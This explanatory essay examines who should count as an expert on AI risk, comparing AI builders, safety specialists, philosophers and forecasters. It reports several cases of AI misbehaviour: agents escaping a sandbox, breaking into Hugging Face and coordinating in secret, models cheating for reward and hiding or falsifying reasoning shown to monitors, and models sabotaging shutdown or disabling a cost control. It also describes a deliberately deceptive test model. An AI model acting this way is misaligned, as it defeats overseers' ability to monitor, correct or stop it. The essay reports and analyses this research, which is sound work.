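# Who counts as an expert on AI risk: AI researchers, safety specialists, philosophers and forecasters

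## What the dispute over AI expertise is about

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, anything from mass unemployment to human extinction. Several groups of people claim to know something about it. AI practitioners build and train AI systems or do technical research on them. AI safety specialists work mainly on how such systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some trained in computer science, others in philosophy or another subject. Professional forecasters estimate the probability of future events and track how accurate their estimates were. These people disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is, and they also disagree about whose answers deserve weight.

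Legislators face the question of who counts as an expert whenever they call witnesses. In December 2025 two professors gave evidence by video to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. One member, Sir Desmond Swayne, had just received an unsolicited book arguing that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. He had never heard of its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The uncorrected transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) shows Swayne asking both witnesses to rate their concern from one to ten. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, said eleven. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at a business school, said four or five, and added that his five should not stop anyone from listening to people who said eleven.

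The New York City Council had ten AI bills to consider on 5 October 2026, according to *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of advanced AI. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. The Speaker then asked the companies for their own estimate. OpenAI's head of policy development replied that she did not know, and that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*).

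Journalists who ask academics also get conflicting answers. The news site The Conversation asked five academics whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). Niusha Shafiabady, a researcher in computational intelligence, said she strongly believed that it does. A reader who goes by the majority would therefore reach a different conclusion from one who trusts Shafiabady's specialism.

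### Five questions under one name

Some of this disagreement comes from witnesses answering different questions. Mollick told the British committee that he studies near-term effects on work and education and regards the debate on extinction as a separate conversation. "AI risk" covers at least five kinds of question, and someone skilled at answering one kind may not be skilled at answering the others.

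What present systems can do is the easiest of the five questions to answer, because people can test it. Mollick's example was GDPval, a study by OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience each set a typical task from their own job, other professionals carried it out, and a third group compared the human's work with an AI model's without knowing which was which. In the summer of 2025, the graders preferred the best model's work about 48% of the time. By December, a newer model had passed 70%. Computer scientists built the models, but the people competent to grade the work came from finance, retail and private investigation.

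At the British hearing, neither Yampolskiy nor Mollick treated how fast AI capabilities will grow as a question that technical knowledge could settle. Asked about the next ten years, Yampolskiy relied on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, rather than on computer science. He called them the best tool available and took from them a date between 2027 and 2030 for AI that can do any useful work an online employee does. Mollick also cited forecasters, but to show how badly they had misjudged the pace.

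A separate question is whether people can keep much more capable systems under control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told the New York council about an internal OpenAI test in which AI agents reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By his account in Gioino, the agents had scored reasonably well on tests of alignment, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend, yet had coordinated in secret for days before OpenAI found out. He concluded that the field is closer to psychology than to engineering, because companies train these systems rather than design them part by part. If he is right, building a model is weaker evidence of understanding it than building a bridge is of understanding the bridge. However, the company's own staff are the first people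 in a position to see such an incident.

The fourth kind of question is about what societies and economies will do with the technology. Mollick said that the people behind ChatGPT had told him they had no idea it would upend education. They knew the system as well as anyone but lacked expertise in schools. Yampolskiy similarly said that adoption can lag behind invention, since engineers had working video telephones in the 1970s but hardly anyone used them until smartphones arrived.

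The last question in dispute is which outcomes matter morally, and how much. The day before the New York hearing, Politico published a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world should accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI. The Speaker asked the companies why the public should accept that trade, a question that no measurement of a model could have answered. The philosopher Huw Price raises a similar issue in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and he complains that well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. For example, if a society measures harm only by deaths and tolerates a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills ten people, then to be consistent it should tolerate no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills ten thousand. Two people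 can therefore agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and still disagree about whether to act on it, depending on how bad they think the catastrophe would be. Moral judgment is also part of the field's definition. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe AI existential safety as preventing risks whose moral significance is comparable to or greater than that of human extinction.

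A figure like Turner's one in three combines answers to several of these questions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a takeover requires that very capable systems arrive, that their developers then fail to control them, and that governments and companies then fail to stop them in time. Someone who gives these steps probabilities of 90%, 60% and 60% gets a risk of about 32%, while someone who gives them 90%, 10% and 30% gets less than 3%. They agree on how likely the systems are to arrive, but their estimates of the risk differ more than tenfold. This is what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls a hybridised question, one that the evidence and skills of a single field are not enough to answer well.

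### Contributory and interactional expertise

Much of the argument over who may speak on AI relies, knowingly or not, on a distinction that the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans introduced. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) starts from the problem that politics moves faster than scientific consensus, so decision-makers have to choose their experts before anyone knows who was right. Earlier sociologists had shown that people without certificates sometimes know things that scientists need, but had not said how to limit who counts as one of these people. Collins and Evans wanted a way to include more people without including everyone.

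Their answer was to classify people by experience. People with contributory expertise know enough to contribute to the work of a field. People with interactional expertise know enough to discuss the field competently with those who do its work, without doing it themselves. The lowest level is no expertise, the position of a sociologist on the first day in someone else's laboratory.

Collins and Evans take their main example from sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills there, and government scientists had to decide how to handle the flocks. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater ran on the fells, and they had long kept animals near a nuclear plant. Drawing on fieldwork by Brian Wynne, Collins and Evans credit the farmers with contributory expertise that in some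 respects exceeded the scientists' own. The scientists lacked the interactional expertise to absorb what the farmers knew, or were unwilling to use it.

Collins himself is the model of the interactional expert. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, until he could argue with the director of their main project about noise in the detectors. He still could not do the experiments or work through the mathematics, which is why American Scientist sums up the idea as talking the talk without walking the walk. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, make a stronger claim than that phrase suggests, that understanding gained through talk alone can be as good as a practitioner's for technical judgments. They call the strongest version of this a bold conjecture, and say they did not really believe it when they began testing it in 2007 on blind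 people, who have spent their lives hearing others talk about seeing. They expected to find the point where conversational fluency broke down, and were surprised when they did not find it.

The idea goes back to a 1990s debate about AI, over whether a computer could be intelligent without a body. Collins took part in it as a sociologist.

Interactional expertise is also hard to acquire, because it takes long immersion in conversation with people who do the work. Collins and Evans suspect that it decays without continued contact. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their later book, ranks knowledge from a field's published literature one step lower, since a reader may not learn which papers the field takes seriously. A philosopher might therefore qualify after years of arguing with the people who train the models, but not just by reading widely about machine learning.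 Collins and Evans worry about people using the term to justify joining technical debates without first showing that they have the expertise.

Collins and Evans separate the question of which fields bear on a decision from the question of who is an expert within those fields. They admit to having almost nothing to say about the first question, which is the one most in dispute for AI. Hardly anyone denies that AI practitioners have contributory expertise in building AI, but people disagree about whether building AI is the relevant field when the subject is control, social upheaval or extinction.

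### The warnings of 2014 to 2018

That quarrel became public after 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on why a machine far cleverer than people might escape their control. Burden et al. recount that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could redesign itself ever faster and leave slowly evolving humans behind. The chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted Musk's comparison in the opening question of its inquiry into AI and robotics, and the chair of the British hearing in December 2025 was still quoting Hawking's warning.

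Martin Rees, an astronomer often named alongside them, was more guarded. In an earlier book he had placed people who predicted runaway machine intelligence at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". In the House of Lords in November 2018, he said that to learn about human behaviour, a machine would have to watch real people at the slow pace of real life, and that AI might never overcome this barrier, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018).

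The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in 2017 that the people issuing the warnings did not work in AI. Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, calls such figures "expanding experts", meaning people who use the prestige they earned in one field to become spokespersons in another. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces their statements in the press between 2014 and 2018 and the influence of those statements on policy documents in the European Union, the UK and the US. It finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) points to three documents from October 2016, one from each place. All three dealt with scenarios of AI out of control, and their drafters had barely consulted AI specialists.

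The policy documents came after the warnings, but that does not show that the warnings shaped them. Galanos cites other scholars who read the three documents as a response to the revival of AI itself, and AI was advancing quickly in those years. The Commons committee also consulted some specialists, asking a panel that included Stephen Muggleton and Nick Jennings, both professors who work on AI, about Musk's demon remark. Two years later a House of Lords committee, which Galanos counts among those that consulted more experts, called many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* objected by invoking Hawking, Musk and Gates, whose prestige had evidently not persuaded the Lords. Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK and found that they regretted their absence from policymaking but showed little will to take part.

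Galanos reserves the word "expert" for people who program and technically advance AI systems, which makes Bostrom an outsider by definition. The study can therefore support the claim that few practitioners took part in these debates, but not that the people who did speak lacked the knowledge that questions of control or morality require, because Galanos's definition excludes them whatever they know about those questions. *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a notice from the cross-party parliamentary group APPG for Future Generations, used the word more broadly, billing both Bostrom and the AI researcher Joanna Bryson as "global experts on AI". Bryson (2018), however, wrote that she would have corrected two things in Bostrom's talk had she spoken after him, and argued for treating progress in AI as a gradient rather than a single leap.

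Some AI researchers had shared the worry all along. In May 2015 Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, complained that the media fixated on Musk, Hawking and Gates, and pointed readers to a list of prominent researchers with similar views. The objection that the worriers lacked credentials became much harder to defend once Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, began giving a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades. By September 2026 the alarm was coming from inside Anthropic, and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described its effect on American lawmakers. As The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* reports, a Washington Post editorial answered that the people closest to AI have no "special knowledge" of machines that do not yet exist. The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI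 company. Brooks had objected that the people sounding the alarm were too far removed from the technology, whereas the Post held that working closely with it was not enough. The two complaints are compatible if Brooks was thinking of what AI systems can do and the Post of how they will develop.

There are four positions in this dispute on whom to believe. Some hold that the people who build AI systems should have the most say, because only by working on these systems can people learn what they can do and how they fail. AI safety specialists, including philosophers, answer that foreseeing how a technology could go badly wrong is a separate skill, which people don't gain by building the technology. Advocates of forecasting would rather trust people with a record of accurate predictions, whatever they studied. Others think that no single group has all the evidence and skills needed to answer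 the hardest questions, and want several disciplines to work on them together.

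## The case for people who build AI systems

Rodney Brooks formerly directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He was already arguing that Hawking and Musk were wrong to fear robots when WBUR interviewed him on the radio for *'We Hardly Understand Anything'* (2016). In July 2017 Musk called AI the biggest risk that civilisation faces and asked for regulation. Two days later, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* (2017), Brooks told a robotics event at MIT that the people giving such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He said that people who do work in the field know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product.

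Brooks named Hawking and Rees in an interview with TechCrunch, which *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) reprints. He explained their mistake by saying that people who see a machine do one thing brilliantly assume it is as broadly competent as a human who could do the same thing, whereas builders have seen how narrow the skill is. He remains sceptical, at least about robots. *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Brooks called Musk's vision of humanoid robot assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

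Brooks was complaining about particular people, but a stronger view is that only computer scientists actively working on AI should claim to be experts on AI safety. There are several reasons for this view, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

### What practice teaches

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He wrote that a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. In a passage quoted by Sherman (2015) in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, the economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark to explain why computers had trouble taking over jobs that need common sense. The remark also applies to people who program computers, since schooling in theory cannot replace their skill either.

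In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and collects rewards for passing tests. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that models get better at collecting the reward by cheating as they become more capable, and may bypass safety guardrails to do it. Anyone can learn about this problem in an afternoon, but someone who has run the training for years is more likely to notice that a score has risen too easily and to know where to look for the cheat, perhaps without being able to explain how.

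This is a good argument for staying close to the work, but Collins and Evans would question whether people need to do the work themselves. Interactional expertise might supply much of the same judgment, although their evidence for it comes from fields other than machine learning.

Practical experience also helps people tell safeguards that work from ones that only sound as if they should. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) describes a meeting at Anthropic where research scientist Evan Hubinger presented a plan to build a deceptive version of the company's model, Claude. It would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to test whether a standard training method, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer, would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan,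 an Anthropic co-founder and former physics professor, suggested that it might, because deceiving people is inefficient. Hubinger replied that if the deception disappeared, they still wouldn't know whether they had tried hard enough to produce it. Even two well-informed people could not settle the question by discussing it without someone building the model.

Legislators need this kind of knowledge. One obvious safeguard is to have models write out their reasoning so that monitors can check it for anything dangerous. But according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the monitors. A law based on this safeguard would therefore depend on something that is becoming less reliable, and the people who train and test the models are likely to find that out first.

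However, the paperclip experiment doesn't support counting computer scientists in general as experts on AI risk. Hubinger is both an AI practitioner and a safety specialist, and he wanted a deceptive model for safety research. A computer scientist who improves film recommendations also works on AI, but has no particular reason to know whether training removes deception.

### Seeing the models first

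Insiders can also see things that nobody else can. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model it called Model 2. The company had noticed an improvement on many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Three months later Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. An Anthropic mathematician had already used one unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety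 requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted the public to hear directly from the employees.

Casar had a point, since outsiders can't replace these people as witnesses to the tests. But Mills's sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many ran the tests and how many only heard about them. The sources also disagreed despite their inside knowledge. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

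Early access also depends on where someone works rather than on how much computer science they know. A lawyer at Anthropic might use Model 2 every day, while most computer science professors have presumably never used it.

### How the experts came to disagree

For several years, the opinions of people who worked on AI seemed to settle the matter against those who were worried. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) reported that few people working on AI were particularly worried about runaway superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, who ran a machine learning laboratory in Montreal, told the magazine that his colleagues did worry about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it could put off investors and students, and that people who believed the claims might attack researchers. In the same month, Sherman quoted Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research,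 who did not think people would lose control of AI. Ford (2018) still wrote in *Architects of Intelligence* that none of the prominent people giving warnings were actual AI experts.

In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that when he became interested in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides internet crackpots took AI risk seriously. Once Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken up, people wanted to hear from real experts in the field. Alexander listed some who took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, among them Stuart Russell, co-author of a classic AI textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. His list refutes the claim that no real expert held this view, but it can't show how common the view was, because he had gone looking for researchers who held it.

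In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published a survey with the claim that few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Of the respondents, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years, which Etzioni treated as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell, who was worried about the risk, had given that answer himself.

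Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers how human-level AI would affect humanity. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect would be bad on balance or extremely bad. "Bad on balance" includes many outcomes other than extinction, and Alexander conceded that researchers who took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to reply. Still, the survey gave reason to doubt, even then, that people who worked on AI were unworried.

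Then two of the most eminent practitioners, Bengio and Hinton, began to give warnings themselves. According to TIME, Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In April 2023 he said that an unexpected acceleration had changed his opinion, and that a year earlier he would probably not have signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Matuschak quotes the remark in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* and notes that Hinton left Google that month to speak openly about the risks. In May, according to the publication Obsolete, the two men were the lead signatories of a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

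Bengio was already a leading expert on neural networks when he complained about fear-mongering, so expertise in building them can't explain why his opinion later changed. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023), he writes that for most of his career, his results seemed so far from human abilities that he did not think about the harm people could do with them. He now calls this "wrong and short-sighted", and says he also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. A defender of the builders could reply that he changed his mind within months because he understood what ChatGPT implied, which seems fair. Experience building AI may help people interpret new evidence quickly without making them look for dangers before the evidence arrives.

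Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. LeCun told her that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was equally calm about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and he blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have held them, for being "leaky and horribly designed". Two weeks earlier, Bengio had told AFP that such autonomous action is the central threat (The Straits Times, *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, 2026).

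Both men accept that the break-in happened, but they disagree about whether it was an ordinary engineering failure, which better design would prevent, or an early case of people losing control of AI. Their shared knowledge of neural networks has not settled this, and since neither works at OpenAI, they presumably know about the incident only from what others have disclosed. LeCun also says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, someone can be excellent at training models but a poor judge of how to contain them, so building AI takes more than one skill.

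Deciding to believe the people who work on AI doesn't settle which of them to believe, because three who won the same prize for the same work disagree about the risk.

### Suspicion of insiders

Anthropic and OpenAI now give warnings themselves, which critics say are self-serving. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) noted that within two weeks both companies had warned that AI was outrunning regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York State Assembly member Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that venture capitalists invest billions more every time someone shouts that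 AI will kill everyone.

LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement very concerned about the dangers of AI.

Money is a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. People were also worrying about superintelligence long before Anthropic existed.

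Brooks dismissed outsiders because they did not know the technology, and the newer critics dismiss insiders because they profit from it. Someone who accepts both arguments has ruled out almost everybody in advance, and no expert's warning could change that person's mind. This is a strong objection to dismissing testimony outright, but a listener can consistently give both groups somewhat less weight. The same caution has to apply to reassuring experts. Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. A critic who ignores him because of his employer should be just as wary of LeCun, who has an AI company of his own.

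Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a shorter answer in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Swayne received. They argue that chief executives' motives for talking about danger have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. That is true, but it mainly helps readers who can assess the arguments about machines for themselves, and people usually turn to experts because they can't.

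### Where practice matters

Marcus judges each of Coxon's claims separately rather than accepting or rejecting them all. Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so Marcus trusts him on what people there think. He sees less reason to believe that technical staff understand how the wider world works, and says that those who predict a war between humans and machines know nothing about war. A person's expertise should likewise be judged separately for each of the five kinds of question about AI risk.

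Practitioners are needed to find out what current AI systems can do, because somebody has to run the models and recognise misleading test results. Before a release, only the developers and the people they invite can run the models. Judging the quality of the output may still require someone who works in the relevant field, such as an accountant or a private investigator.

Working on AI systems helps people predict how fast AI will improve, since staff who already use the next model know something the public doesn't. This doesn't show that practitioners have predicted AI well, and even eminent experts can be wrong about their own field. Dafoe and Russell recall that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain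 reaction.

Working out how to keep AI under control partly requires practitioners, because the only way to tell whether a safeguard holds on current models is to try it on them. It is harder to tell whether it would hold on much more capable models, because no one has built them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, Axios reported. A former OpenAI safety employee wants Silicon Valley to rely on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* (2026). Such experts may never have trained a model, but they know how to keep a single failure from becoming a disaster.

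Skill at building AI is mostly irrelevant to predicting what schools, armies or labour markets will do with it, though AI builders can tell the people who study those areas what the technology can do.

Expertise in building AI is also irrelevant to moral questions. Bengio begins his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) by saying that he is "not an ethics expert". Hans Moravec, a roboticist on Alexander's list, predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050 and end human dominance. He welcomed this because he regarded intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Bengio fears a future in which AI no longer needs human beings, and neither man's knowledge of building machines can show whose attitude is right.

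## The case for AI safety specialists, including philosophers

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who rated his concern at eleven out of ten for the British committee, doesn't think a career in AI research makes anyone an authority on its dangers. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), he calls many eminent doubters "wrong experts", meaning accomplished AI researchers who have never worked on safety. Most of them know one branch of the field, such as computer vision, and he sees no reason that should qualify them in another. He argues that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert, and that someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits.

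AI safety specialists study how a system might behave in conditions its makers didn't plan for, which may be a separate skill from building one. Similarly, a security expert looks for what an attacker could make a program do, while its developer wants it to work when people use it as intended.

Critics often object that many leading safety researchers don't write code. Yampolskiy replies that people can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory. That is true of the danger in general, but judging whether a particular laboratory's precautions work takes someone who knows laboratories. His comparisons with security experts and fire engineers also slightly overstate the expertise of AI safety specialists. Security experts and fire engineers can check their advice against thousands of real break-ins and fires. AI safety can be a subject of its own, but its specialists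 have no comparable record of disasters to learn from and may not have mastered it yet.

It isn't clear what counts as AI safety research. The simplest definition would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition appealing but argue that it fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. Taken literally, it would make anyone who removes bias from hiring software a safety specialist, even if they had never thought about losing control of AI.

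### What AI researchers know about safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides measurements of how little AI researchers know about safety, which Yampolskiy did not offer. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a safety fellowship in Cambridge where Field ran the project.

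Respondents rated how well they knew four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety concepts was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems even when they become more capable than their supervisors. Another was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal.

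Field's tables show that 21% of the experts knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard of it. More than a third had therefore heard of it, although the abstract says only 21% had. For scalable oversight, 23% knew the concept well or fairly well, 19% knew a little about it, and 58% had at most heard of it.

These numbers are less damning than they look, because about 43% of the same people had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in the theory of their own subject, machine learning. Some respondents also evidently believed in something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term, since about half agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.

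Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree with it less, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, which overstates it. More strikingly, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Safety researchers' answers to such questions differed greatly from everyone else's, although the decimals in their average scores suggest that only seven of them answered.

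Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. But it could equally be that worried people choose to read the literature, so the link between familiarity and worry doesn't show that sceptics need to read more. Recruiting through a safety fellowship also added people who were bound to know the safety terms and likely to be worried.

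One part of the study could have distinguished between the two explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three contained warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If ignorance causes complacency, the warnings should have raised concern more than the WIRED article did. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It would be more informative to pay sceptical researchers to spend a few weeks on the safety literature and then ask them again.

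Field's results support Yampolskiy's narrower claim that many skilled AI researchers haven't studied safety. Whether they are missing anything important depends on how good the safety literature is.

### Instrumental convergence, from argument to experiment

Instrumental convergence is a fair test of that literature, because it began as pure theory and researchers can now look for it in real systems. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems which pursue goals would develop "drives" to preserve themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, even if those goals had nothing to do with these things. Bostrom developed the idea and gave it its present name. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine tasked with making paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from interfering, even if it doesn't hate people or fear death, because interference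 would mean fewer paperclips.

Nate Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 that it is hard to give a machine the right attitude to its own off switch. As Burden et al. summarise the difficulty, a machine that values being shut down less than carrying on will resist, while one that values shutdown more will try to make people press the button. If its designers make it indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they don't pay off. The theorists could find this problem before anyone had a machine capable of such behaviour.

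Philosophers have also found gaps in the theory. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doesn't dispute that staying switched on would help an AI system achieve many goals, but denies that the system would therefore resist being shut down. A system may have several goals, including respecting people's wishes. The argument that it would resist also has to cover the case that matters most, in which staying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so a system with those goals would have a reason to accept shutdown. To conclude that it would resist anyway, one has to assume that it cares little about human welfare or that its other goals outweigh that concern. Thorstad objects that people who use the argument haven't properly defended such assumptions.

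Early experiments seemed to support the theory. Some leading models kept working through a list of maths problems after a warning that continuing would shut them down, and they sabotaged the shutdown in most runs. Thorstad points out that when researchers at Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer, the resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. The models may simply have treated finishing the problems as their main instruction.

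In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed a test to reduce this kind of confusion. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, a cost control was about to stop a machine learning model's training. The AI agent could save a copy of the work and request an extension, or it could disable the control. The researchers ran each task in eight versions, which varied factors such as whether the agent was being watched and how much was at stake.

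Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference. But when the researchers blocked the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. This is roughly what one would expect from Omohundro's reasoning, on a very small scale. The behaviour is far less extreme than a machine fighting for its survival, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that it needn't come from strategic planning against human interests. The experiment took philosophical as well as technical work, since the three researchers, including the philosopher Leonard Dung, had to decide what would count as breaking a rule because it is useful.

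### How much reassurance is enough

Huw Price's principle that worse failures must be less likely before anyone ignores them also affects how much to trust experts. Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He compares the debate with a criminal trial, where the prosecution bears the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad. With AI, wrongly dismissing a real danger would be far worse than wrongly worrying about an imaginary one, so he puts the burden on those who want to dismiss the danger. He uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

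Almost no expert's word can provide that much reassurance. Suppose an eminent researcher says AI cannot cause human extinction, and researchers who speak so confidently are right 99 times out of 100. If the chance of extinction is 10% when this one is wrong, the risk is still 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but that risk is ten thousand times Price's limit. Price is sceptical of dismissive experts, even those who know the field well, because he doubts that they have allowed for the chance that they are wrong.

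A philosopher can make this argument without knowing how a neural network works, and it usefully corrects commentators who treat "unlikely" as meaning "safe". But it gives no reason to think that the risk is high. Nobody could prove in advance that a new technology meets a limit of 1 in 10 million, and airlines reached their present safety by learning from crashes. Price mostly uses the limit to argue that people should take the risk seriously, which is much easier to defend than requiring proof that the technology meets the limit.

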